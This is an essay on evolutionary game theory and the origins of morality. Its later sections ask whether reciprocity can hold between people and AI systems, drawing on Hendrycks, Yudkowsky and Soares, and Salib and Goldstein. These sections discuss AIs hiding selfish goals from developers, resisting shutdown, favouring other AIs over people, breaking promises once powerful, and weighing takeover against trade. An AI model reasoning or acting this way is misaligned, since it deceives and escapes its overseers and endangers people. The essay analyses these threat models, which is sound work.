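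Assortment can make this mixture unstable. Suppose people meet their own type with probability r and otherwise meet someone at random. The greedy still average 1/3 only if half their partners are modest, so the modest must become more common. A rare fair person then gets an average of 1/4 from modest partners and r/2 from other fair people, which together exceed the other types' 1/3 when r > 1/6. In simulations by D'Arms and colleagues, the unequal mixture had virtually disappeared when the correlation between types reached 0.2.

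The explanation therefore depends on assortment, the tendency of people with similar strategies to interact with each other. Skyrms accepts that without it the chance of an unequal outcome is too large to neglect, and he calls his explanatory claim modest. D'Arms and colleagues question whether such assortment is realistic, since greedy people would do best by seeking out modest partners and avoiding one another.

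The economist Ken Binmore has a more ambitious theory, which in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007) starts from food sharing, a form of insurance against hunger among animals. By the folk theorem, many ways of sharing could be stable, so a group needs a way to settle on one. *Game Theory and the Social Contract* argues that fairness norms evolved to do this. In Binmore's account, as Rasmusen (1995) explains in a review, people obey an established convention out of self-interest but judge which conventions are fair by playing an imaginary "game of morals".

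In that game, people choose an arrangement without knowing which role they will have. Suppose one stable arrangement gives 5 to one person and 1 to the other, while another gives each person 2. Someone equally likely to have either role would get 3 on average from the unequal arrangement and might choose it. But nobody outside the game can enforce the choice, and whoever ended up with 1 would ask to draw the roles again. Binmore concludes that only the equal arrangement would last, which puts him close to John Rawls's egalitarianism.

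Treating a payoff of 2 for one person as equal to a payoff of 2 for another requires a common scale. Binmore's *Kitcher on Natural Morality* takes this scale from John Harsanyi's work on empathetic preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in a different situation. It presents the resulting fairness criteria as products of evolution too. But if those criteria evolved where some people had more power than others, an arrangement that counts as equal may still favour the powerful.

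Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation holds that moral rules solve recurring problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting earlier possession. Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested this prediction in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) by searching ethnographic records of 60 societies. They found 962 moral judgements of these behaviours, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a sign of dominance.

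This is good evidence that approval of cooperation is widespread. But the search covered only judgements of cooperative behaviour, so it could not show that all moral rules concern cooperation. It did not cover food taboos or rules about ritual purity, for example. A society that praises loyalty and courage may also be praising its warriors for raiding the next village.

### Behaviour and moral judgement

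A population can divide resources equally without anyone having a concept of justice. In *Games Social Animals Play*, Kitcher (1999) imagines a greedy mutant among fair bargainers. Skyrms's model explains why the mutant's strategy dies out, but not why the others would resent the mutant, or why they would regard greed differently from any other conflict of interest.

In the concluding section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that a man who calls someone his enemy speaks from his own situation, but when he calls the same person vicious, he takes up a point of view that he expects his whole audience to share. To explain morality in this sense, a theory must also explain why people judge from a common point of view, even when they judge strangers whose behaviour cannot affect them.

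Justin D'Arms (2000) raises a related objection in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?*, arguing that Skyrms's model violates the constraints set by a sanction-based conception of morality. In the model, a person who demands too much loses the resource. That loss is enough to discourage greed, so guilt would add nothing, even though it is a large part of what people mean by having a conscience.

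Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, argues that modellers can include moral emotions if they define them by what provokes them and what they incline people to do. In his example, some agents suffer an extra loss when a partner exploits them, and may punish the partner even though this leaves them worse off. When such an agent defects, it differs from an ordinary defector even though both make the same move. This answers the charge that models can represent only outward behaviour, but it won't satisfy those who think that guilt essentially involves a feeling or a judgement, since an unfeeling machine could have the same inclinations. Volkov claims only that evolutionary models can represent one reasonable conception of morality.

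Kitcher also objects that the bargaining game gives both players equal strength and assumes they will accept getting nothing if they ask for too much. Among our ancestors, one party could often have taken the fruit by force. Kitcher thinks weaker animals first gained a share by forming coalitions, as chimpanzees do. Two animals with strengths of 4 and 3 can together drive off one with a strength of 6. But an animal weaker than most may do best by accepting poor terms, because that makes it a more attractive partner. So the weak may have learned to accept less than half through the same process that ended open fighting.

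### Does self-interest give each person a reason?

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon suggests that justice is a compromise. People would most like to wrong others without penalty, and would least like to suffer wrongs they cannot avenge, so they agree not to wrong one another. He then tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one. He wants Socrates to show that justice is worth having even for someone who would get away with injustice.

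Hume describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that society would collapse without honesty and is honest nearly all the time. But he makes an exception when a single theft or broken promise would bring him a large gain and do society no noticeable harm. Evolutionary stability provides no argument against him, because if cheating only when it is safe earns more than honesty, honesty is not stable against that strategy.

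Hume admits that he can offer little to convince someone who feels no reluctance to cheat. He points out that knaves who plan to cheat only in moderation often go too far and lose everyone's trust. This risk of misjudgement, which may also favour lasting dispositions over calculation, gives even a selfish person some reason to be careful, but a knave with better judgement could avoid it. Hume's main reply is that an honest person values a clear conscience more than money, and that successful knaves have given this up for "worthless toys and gewgaws". *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) interprets this argument as hedonistic, because it rests on the greater pleasure and security of a modest, cultivated life, and calls it an incomplete defence of justice. The argument gives people who already have a conscience a good reason to follow it, without giving the knave a reason to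 acquire one.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever best serves their own interests on each occasion. A constrained maximiser keeps to fair and mutually beneficial arrangements with people they expect to do the same, and otherwise pursues their own interests. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, because others will offer you arrangements they would not offer a straightforward maximiser.

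This is Frank's point about detectable commitment turned into advice, with straightforward maximisers in place of mimics. As before, let constrained maximisers pass for trustworthy with probability h and straightforward maximisers with probability m. If a share z of the population consists of constrained maximisers, the expected payoffs in the donation game are:

Constrained: zh(b − c) − (1 − z)mc  
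Straightforward: zmb

With b = 3 and c = 1, constrained maximisers do better when:

h/m > 1.5 + 0.5(1 − z)/z

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise one another more than twice as often as they mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of themselves. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, they must do so more than six times as often.

Suppose nobody can read anyone else's disposition, as when strangers trade through anonymous accounts. If constrained maximisers help because they expect most of their partners to help too, each averages 3z − 1. A straightforward maximiser averages 3z among the same people, so constraint lowers a person's payoff by 1 however many others are constrained. Gauthier accepted that his argument fails if dispositions are completely hidden. He thought real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their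 dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing.

Translucency may not be enough to defeat the sensible knave. Gauthier compared only two dispositions, but someone could have the habits of a constrained maximiser and abandon them only when the prize is large and discovery very unlikely. Such a person would behave sincerely on almost every occasion that others could learn from, and might never face a temptation large and safe enough to act on.

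Derek Parfit raised a different difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a man threatened by a robber who wants his gold. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but the foolish things he does under its influence are still irrational. Similarly, becoming trustworthy could be in a person's interests even if keeping their word on some later occasion were not. Gauthier held that if the disposition is rational, so are the acts that come from it. A knave who can still choose whether to keep his word when the time comes will want a further argument for that claim.

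### Does evolution undermine moral beliefs?

An evolutionary explanation might also count against moral norms. People who mistake a tiger for a rock tend to die, so selection favours true beliefs about tigers. Moral beliefs seem different. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* explains that believing one ought to return favours or care for one's children may help a person survive and reproduce by changing their behaviour, whether or not the belief is true. Darwin suggested that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

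Sharon Street, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), directed this argument at realists, who believe that some things are valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes. If selection shaped our values independently of the truth about what is valuable, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched that truth. If realists say instead that selection favoured people who could perceive the truth, they need to explain how perceiving it helped anyone reproduce. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that certain values made people behave in ways that left more descendants. She rejects realism and holds that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

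Richard Joyce reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). Suppose you discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The belief might be true, but you would no longer be justified in holding it until you found independent evidence. Joyce thinks learning about the evolution of morality should affect our moral beliefs in the same way.

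Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser reply in *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017) that selection did favor true moral beliefs to some extent. They identify moral facts with facts about cooperation and the conditions and practices that support it. Accurate beliefs about these matters are useful, so they would spread for much the same reason as accurate beliefs about tigers. If a village came to believe that it could safely ignore every broken promise, for example, its members would soon stop keeping promises to one another.

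Sterelny and Fraser call this vindication partial, because selection also shaped moral thinking in ways that had nothing to do with truth. Most people think that cruelty is wrong even when it doesn't harm cooperation, and that moral duties bind people who don't care about cooperation. Discovering what sustains cooperation would not by itself establish either belief. It also wouldn't establish whom we should cooperate with, since a slave-trading company may depend on its partners keeping their promises. The vindication works best for beliefs such as "broken promises destroy trust", which were always partly about how people behave.

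### Stable norms can be harmful

Cooperation between two people can rest on the threat of withdrawing help. In larger groups, people often punish offenders directly, which can make almost any rule stable. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows this for moralistic strategies, whose users obey a rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and also punish anyone who fails to punish.

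A rule can be stable in a group of ten even if each member loses 5 by obeying it and nobody benefits, provided that members punish both those who break it and those who decline to punish offenders. Suppose each penalty takes 1 from the person punished and 0.2 from the person who imposes it. Someone who breaks the rule saves 5 but loses 9 to penalties from the other members. Someone who obeys but declines to punish an offender saves 0.2 and also loses 9. Nobody can gain by stopping alone. The rule would remain stable even if each member's obedience also took 1 from every other member, leaving everyone 14 worse off than without the rule, because neither calculation depends on how obedience affects other members.

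Occasional lapses make the rule more secure, as they do in the repeated game, because they expose people who are unwilling to punish. Without lapses, the number of such people could grow by drift.

People must also have a reason to start punishing. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing defectors benefits the whole group, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can do better than those who punish. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, found that competition between groups could sustain punishment in larger groups than it could sustain simple cooperation. Punishers have little to do when defectors are rare, so their disadvantage within the group shrinks as cooperation spreads.

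Competition between groups might also favour useful rules over harmful ones, if groups with useful rules prosper or attract imitators. But this may take a long time, and a rule can help one group defeat another while making life worse for people in both.

Foot-binding in China lasted about a thousand years. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) that families bound their daughters' feet because men would not otherwise marry them, so no family could stop by itself. Reformers formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, and the practice largely disappeared within a generation. Its long survival showed how hard it was for one family to stop, not that the custom was good for anyone. In *Evolution and the Social Contract* (2009), Skyrms likewise accepts that existing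 social contracts are not altogether admirable and that people can change them.

### Those who cannot return a benefit or a harm

Reciprocity makes a person's protection depend on what they can give or withhold. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon points out that anyone strong enough to wrong others without fear would therefore be mad to agree to justice.

Hume says so even more openly in *Of Justice*. He holds that justice exists only because it is useful, and that it would have no place where goods were unlimited or where everyone was starving. He then imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says we would be bound "by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage to these creatures", but not by justice, and they could have no property. Society, he says, requires a degree of equality.

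Hume says that this is plainly our position towards animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them as towards animals, and to abandon justice and humanity. He also says that many nations have reduced women to something like slavery, though he thinks women's charms usually enable them to break up the alliance among men. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial and discusses rough equality of power as a condition of justice.

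Trade and contact can extend reciprocity to more people. Hume describes how rules of justice spread from families to societies and then between societies, as each finds the others useful. People who have little power separately can also gain it by forming coalitions. But neither process need ever reach infants with no relatives, people with severe disabilities, or animals that we have no use for. People who will live two centuries from now can do nothing for us or to us. In the condition wb > c, b here is the benefit that the other party could return, and if it is zero, no value of w makes helping advantageous to the helper. Gauthier accepted this, and placed animals and some severely disabled people outside the morality he was defending.

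Reputation could protect an abandoned infant if observers condemned people who refused to help, because helping could then leave the helper better off. But observers could instead condemn those who help, and that norm might be just as stable. The infant's safety would therefore depend on which norm the observers happened to hold.

Hume thought such creatures still had some moral claim on us. In his view, the sentiment of humanity extends to everyone, and cruelty in any country or period displeases us. But they lack rights that they could insist on. Sympathy is a doubtful substitute for such rights, given how easily Europeans abandoned it in his own example.

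Impartial moral theories give moral standing even to those who can't reciprocate. Jeremy Bentham thought the important question about animals was whether they can suffer, and Peter Singer built on this to argue that equal interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them. Immanuel Kant held that people have a dignity that doesn't depend on their usefulness. T. M. Scanlon asks which principles no one could reasonably reject, and the weak can have excellent reasons to reject a principle that lets the strong do as they like. Brian Barry contrasted this sort of impartial justice with justice as mutual advantage, which fails people when they most need justice.

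Even impartial theories can reintroduce the condition of equal power. Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that Rawls did so by assuming, as Hume had, that the parties to a social contract have roughly equal powers. This assumption led him to postpone the question of what society owes to people with severe disabilities.

Defenders of reciprocity can ask why anyone should obey an impartial theory if it requires sacrifices that nobody will return. Impartial theorists can answer that a reason to help someone need not be self-interested. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer also defended impartiality against debunking in 2012, arguing that selection was unlikely to have favoured equal concern for distant strangers, so an evolutionary explanation cannot discredit that principle as it might discredit loyalty to one's own group. Guy Kahane objected that the principle gives no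 guidance until we know what is good or bad for people, and evolution can easily explain why we think pain is bad. If debunking works at all, then, it may discredit impartial morality too.

### Norms that the models favour

The models do support some practical advice for people who want to keep cooperation going and who have roughly equal power. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9 where the table gives figures, the conditions are:

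| Norm | When the models favour it |
|---|---|
| Open by cooperating | The two are likely to meet again (w > c/b), and more than about 5.6% of partners reciprocate |
| Answer wrongs in proportion | The expected response takes more from the cheat than cheating brought in |
| Forgive errors | Mistakes happen, but people forgive fewer than about 63% of defections |
| Report truthfully | Both sides benefit from the truth, or lying would lose the speaker more than it gains |

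A single refusal in return is enough to deter a cheat, who saves 1 by refusing to help once and then loses an expected 2.7. If the partner never cooperated again, accidents would be far more damaging. After a single slip between two well-meaning people, the one who slipped would lose 17 and the other 21, compared with 1.7 and 2.1 if the partner refused only once.

The more often people notice cheating, the less retaliation they need to deter it. If partners notice only 30% of refusals, answering each one they notice with a single refusal takes an average of 0.81 from the cheat, which is less than the 1 the cheat saved. Answering with two refusals takes about 1.54, which is enough to deter cheating.

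Forgiveness requires more care when third parties are watching, because forgiving an offender privately can leave them disagreeing about the offender's standing. An open apology that everyone accepts avoids this.

The prospect of losing future fees does not deter an adviser from a lie that would earn more than those fees, so the incentive to be honest is weakest in large decisions, where people most want honesty. Clients can reduce the temptation by checking large claims more carefully than small ones, or by dividing a large decision into several smaller ones so that no single lie is worth losing those fees.

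## Whether the conditions for reciprocity hold between people and AI systems

The formulas for reciprocity apply to any two parties whose choices affect each other, including a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system. They matter most for an AI that pursues its own goals, since one that wanted only what its users want would help them without getting anything in return. If an AI with its own goals became far more capable than people, norms that work between rough equals might stop working.

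### Five conditions for reciprocity

Reciprocity depends on the same partners meeting again. People who use an AI every day may not be dealing with the same partner each time, because developers regularly replace their systems. A system that keeps no record of earlier conversations also can't return a favour. The reciprocal relationship would end if the AI became strong enough to take what it wanted, and the AI might see that ending coming, unlike the random endings in the repeated game.

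Each party also needs the power to retaliate. For now people have most of that power, since they can retrain an AI or switch it off. They may not use it fairly, as the experiment with replaceable co-players suggests. A threat of shutdown also deters an AI only if good behaviour would prevent the shutdown. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that laws punishing AIs would add little deterrence for this reason, because under current law an AI whose goals differ from its owner's can already expect the owner to switch it off. If AIs became able to resist shutdown, people could still refuse to help them, but that would matter only to an AI that wanted their help.

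The usefulness of people is therefore the condition most at risk. In wb > c, c is now what the AI gives up by helping a person, and b is what the person's help in return is worth to the AI. Suppose c stays at 1 while the AI learns to do for itself most of what people used to do for it:

| Value to the AI of a person's help (b) | Continuation probability (w) must exceed | Average number of meetings must exceed |
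|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1 or less | No w is enough | No number is enough |

The condition must hold separately for each side. A person who gives up 1 to get help worth 100 has reason to cooperate whenever w is above 0.01, but the AI's threshold is still 0.91.

Slow replies have a similar effect. AI Safety Book, the website of a textbook by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, notes that people may take much longer than AIs to return a favour. Suppose a relationship has a 0.9 chance of surviving each hour. If a person takes 10 hours to reply, the relationship has a 0.35 chance of lasting that long, which is just enough for reciprocity when b = 3. After 11 hours the chance is 0.31, which is too low. An AI that replied within the hour would be a worthwhile partner even if b were only 1.2.

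Reciprocators must also be able to recognise each other. An animal has one body and one history, but software can run as thousands of copies, and its developer can change it overnight. If one copy breaks a promise, refusing to deal with another copy may not punish the culprit. A cheat might also return under a new name. At w = 0.9, a defector that met a trusting partner under a new name every round would expect to earn 30, compared with 20 for cooperating.

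Reputation could replace direct experience if reports were accurate enough. But as b falls from 3 to 1.1, the share of false reports that cooperation can survive falls from a third to about 4.5%, even if reports reach everyone. People may struggle to judge AIs that accurately. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) warns that training rewards an AI for saying what people believe is true. An AI that knows more than its trainers could learn to tell them what they expect to hear, and its good reputation would then be weak evidence of its honesty.

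People also have reputations to keep. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall that in 2024 ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000. Some of these users never intended to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think these false promises were wrong even though ChatGPT is probably not conscious, because fair dealing should not depend on what the other party is made of.

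### Why AIs might favour each other

Hendrycks expects reciprocity between people and AIs to fail, and thinks it could make matters worse for people. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more copies than others. AIs meet all three, since developers build many kinds, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that perform best. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He expects competition between companies and between countries to favour such AIs.

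He accepts that even a selfish AI would have reason to exchange favours with people of similar ability. But once AIs were far more capable than any human, they would gain little from cooperating with us. He compares this to how rarely we cooperate with ravens, because they have so little to offer us. AIs would still be useful to one another, so reciprocity could develop among them and leave people out.

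Kin selection could widen the gap. Two copies of the same AI share all their information, so by analogy with Hamilton's rule, their relatedness (r) is 1 and one copy should help another whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Between an AI and a person, r is close to zero, so the benefit would have to be far larger than the cost. Hendrycks also argues that groups made up only of AIs would outcompete mixed groups unless the people in them added something. Both mechanisms lead AIs to cooperate with each other but give them no reason to cooperate with people.

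This argument shows that reciprocity by itself would be a poor safeguard once people had little to offer. To show that AIs will be selfish, Hendrycks must also show that selection will favour selfishness, and his critics have focused on that claim.

### Selection by people

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on his blog Marginal Revolution, that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on. Most people do not look for ruthless employees, so they may not choose ruthless AIs either. He adds that people can give AIs contracts that reward good work, as employers do, and can stop investing in those that shirk. He asks why Hendrycks offers no formal model of these choices.

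Cowen is right that selection by people can favour cooperative AIs, but only if people can recognise exploitation often enough to outweigh its advantages. Suppose, as a very simple model, that exploitative AIs perform 25% better than honest ones, so people make 25% more copies of them but discard every one they catch exploiting someone. If people catch a share d of the exploitative AIs, that type leaves 1.25(1 − d) copies for each copy of the honest type, so it dies out if d is more than 20%. If exploitation doubled an AI's performance, people would have to catch more than half.

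The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, make a more detailed case against Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding also meets them and has produced many meek and obedient animals. Breeders often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from reproducing, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. AI development is closer to domestication, because developers decide which systems to build, copy and abandon.

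AI development also differs from natural selection because developers borrow ideas from many systems and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas animals inherit small variations from one or two parents. Competition doesn't necessarily make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. Boudry and Friederich admit that regulators know much more about how aircraft fail than about how a general-purpose AI might fail.

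Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. He doubts that the distinction between artificial and natural selection helps much, because companies under competitive pressure must choose whatever keeps them competitive. Even if one developer selects against selfishness, another may build a more selfish and more successful AI. An AI might also realise what its developers are looking for and hide its selfish goals. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would have to be selfish already to do this, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to the evolutionary argument, but an AI that became selfish in some other way could still hide its goals.

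The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army might want lethal AIs. They also agree that AIs would be very dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves without human control and competing for resources. As long as people control which AIs get copied, cooperation need not depend on reciprocity, just as a sheepdog can obey without expecting a favour in return.

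A cooperative disposition could also outlast the conditions that produced it, as the taste for sugar has. Hendrycks himself notes that reciprocity needs no explicit calculation if helping has become a habit. How long the habit lasts depends on how strongly selection acts against it. If helpful AIs leave 1% fewer copies per generation, their share falls from 99% to 1% in about 920 generations. That would take 23,000 years if each generation lasted 25 years, as in humans, but two and a half years if each lasted a day. But selection requires variation, and developers can copy software almost perfectly. If nobody introduced a less helpful variant, the disposition could last indefinitely.

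### Would a stronger AI keep its promises?

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a young AI that people could still shut down. People let it become a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, because it promises to use a large share of its resources afterwards to build a future they would want. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the AI would break its promise, because it would have neither a sense of honour nor a practical reason to keep it.

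Yudkowsky and Soares regard human honour as an evolutionary shortcut. Keeping promises is useful because it earns a reputation, but natural selection could not easily produce genes that made people keep only the promises that would benefit them in the long run. A general dislike of lying and cheating was easier to evolve. Developers train AIs by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to improve its results, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would produce the same shortcut. A sufficiently capable AI could work out when honesty was useful and be honest only then. They expect that even an AI trained specifically to keep deals would end up with a goal that only resembles keeping them, much as our taste for ice cream only loosely serves reproduction.

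This shows only that training may fail to reproduce human honour, not that it will. If evolution could build a general rule more easily than a long list of exceptions, the same may be true of training. Developers can also reward promise-keeping directly, even when breaking a promise would be advantageous, whereas natural selection rewarded only reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals after such training, but they expect the disposition to fail as an AI becomes superintelligent. They compare its earlier promises to those an adult made at age four.

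If an AI becomes so strong that nobody can punish it, the threat of retaliation no longer gives it a reason to keep its agreements, as in the last round of a repeated game. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once those nations could no longer resist. People could refuse to make deals with AIs that would later break them if they could tell which ones those were, but an AI that is sincere today may want something different later.

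They illustrate the problem with a used car that is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it does not. At a price of $8,000, the buyer should accept only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. A salesman who can tell that the buyer knows nothing about cars will bring out a broken one, so the buyer's chance of getting a working car is lower than the overall share of cars that work. An AI that could tell how little people understood about it would be in a similar position to the salesman.

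### Cooperation as a convergent outcome

The practical argument is weaker if the AI still has to live with others of similar strength. The conditions for reciprocity don't depend on biology, so agents with very different origins and goals might converge on rules against theft and broken promises because they benefit from them. Binmore sees human moral codes as equilibria of this kind.

Other AIs might give a powerful AI a reason to treat people well. Suppose it could gain 5 by breaking a promise to people, and its future dealings with other AIs are worth 20 in total, split evenly among them. It would lose its dealings with any AI that heard about the broken promise and disapproved. If all of them would disapprove, it would keep the promise whenever it expected more than a quarter of them to find out. They might have good reason to disapprove, since an AI that cheats the weak may cheat them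 too if they become weaker than it.

But AIs could also adopt a norm that protects only AIs. The folk theorem allows many equilibria and doesn't require one that includes people. The European powers that broke their treaties with Native Americans evidently did not fear for their reputations enough to honor the treaties. Hendrycks similarly observes that when people try Rawls's exercise of choosing a society's rules without knowing their own place in it, they rarely consider that they might be an animal, such as a cow.

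Hendrycks sees some hope in an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that band together, with human help, to restrain any member that tries to dominate. He compares it to the way groups of people resist would-be tyrants. The arrangement works only if no single AI is stronger than the rest combined, and it would be disastrous if the whole group turned against people.

Gratitude is another possible basis for including us. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that favourable treatment of people might follow from a more basic principle of loyalty or reciprocity towards those who allowed an agent to exist. Such a principle would cover people even if they had nothing left to offer. But gratitude rewards past benefits, whereas w and b concern future ones, so the AI would need a lasting disposition to be grateful.

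### Legal rights as a basis for trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs more reason to value future dealings with people. They argue that current law puts people and highly capable AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with 80% overlap, so the owner has reason to switch it off or reprogram it. The AI has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act against it. Each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace.

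Their solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People might then give an AI computing power, for example, in return for a cure for a disease. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it. Small contracts are enforceable, and each leaves both parties better off. The prospect of many more of them would give each side a reason to keep the peace.

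In their view, a simple right not to be switched off would do less than trade. It would benefit AIs only by making people worse off, and people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable. Trade creates new value for both sides, and it would also give AIs property that a court could take away.

The proposal depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could remain true even if AIs were better at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can design 100 parts or inspect 50 in an hour, while a person can design one or inspect two. If the person spends an hour inspecting two parts for the AI in exchange for two designs, they get twice as many designs as they could have made alone. The AI also gains, because the designs take it 72 seconds and the inspections would have taken it 144.

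Both sides gain, but the AI gains very little. If it needs more than 72 seconds to explain the job and check the result, it will do the inspections itself. Comparative advantage shows only that trade is better than no dealings, but a powerful AI could also consider taking people's resources by force. Suppose trade is worth 1 a year to the AI and has a 0.95 chance of continuing each year, for an expected total of 20. Peace is then better for the AI than a takeover that would be worth 15 after subtracting the damage from fighting. If the yearly value of trade fell to 0.5, the expected total would be only 10, and takeover would be better.

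Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run value of trade to be enormous, though they accept that AI rights would not prevent every conflict. Hendrycks instead recommends giving AIs no rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs spread. The choice depends partly on whether people are more likely to lose their control over AIs first or their usefulness to AIs as trading partners. A history of fair trade could be valuable if people lose control while they are still useful, but if they lose their usefulness first, the incentive for AIs to trade may disappear just when people need it.

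### Dispositions and identities by design

Cooperation had to evolve through its effects on reproduction, but designers can try to build it into an AI. The simplest way is to train the AI to care about the people it deals with. If it values a person's gain at a fraction k of its own, it helps when kb > c, where b is now the benefit to the person. Greater ability then makes the AI more likely to help. If it could provide help worth 100 at a cost of 1, it would need a k only slightly above 0.01, even if the person could do nothing for it. Under reciprocity, greater ability makes cooperation harder to sustain because the AI has less need of anyone's help.

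Such a disposition still has to survive training, later changes to the AI and competition from less caring systems. Designers must also choose a training objective, and one that leaves out trust could do serious harm. Kuipers, in *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects others to behave well. He argues that game theory is useful when the payoffs include everything important, but that an agent with poorly chosen payoffs will deliberately exploit partners who trust it. Those partners become less willing to cooperate with anyone, which leaves society with fewer resources to deal with threats such as climate change.

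The loss is easy to overlook because it is spread so widely. Suppose 1,000 AI agents work in a market, and each can gain 1 by misleading a customer. Each deception makes customers a little more suspicious, which lowers every agent's future earnings by 0.01. An agent that cheats gains 0.99 overall, but the agents together lose 10 in future earnings, not counting the harm to customers. If all of them cheat once, each gains 1 and loses 10. An agent trained to maximise only its own earnings would cheat anyway.

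Kuipers's argument is conceptual and does not measure how fast trust erodes. It also does not apply to every game-theoretic model, since the repeated prisoner's dilemma counts the future help that a cheater will lose. But that model covers only the relationship between two players, so it would leave out the damage to other agents in the market.

Designers could also give AIs lasting identities. If an AI lost f by starting again under a new name, cheating would save it c now but lose it f if the game continued, so it would have no reason to cheat when wf > c. At w = 0.9 and c = 1, f must exceed about 1.11. This loss could come from a deposit or from a period in which newcomers receive less help. People could also treat all copies of an AI as one party, so that one copy's cheating would damage the reputation of thousands of others. This would deter only an AI that cared what happened to its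 other copies, and it would be unfair to copies that had behaved well.

### Agents that read each other's code

Software can show another party exactly how it will decide, which no animal can do. In a game that uses this ability, each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing a move. Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In such an equilibrium, the programs can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once.

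One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes the other defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict what it would do. But if the opponent does the same, neither ever reaches a decision, because each must first finish simulating the other.

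Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, solve this with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem as likely to defect as to cooperate, since each is waiting for proof about the other. They in fact cooperate, for the following reason:

1. If there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each will find it and cooperate.
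2. So it is provable that, if "both cooperate" has a proof, then both cooperate.
3. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, any statement for which this can be shown is itself provable.
4. "Both cooperate" therefore has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will too, so no program can exploit it as long as the rules of arithmetic it uses don't lead to false conclusions.

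FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a constant defector. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the player choosing the row earns:

| | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
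|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
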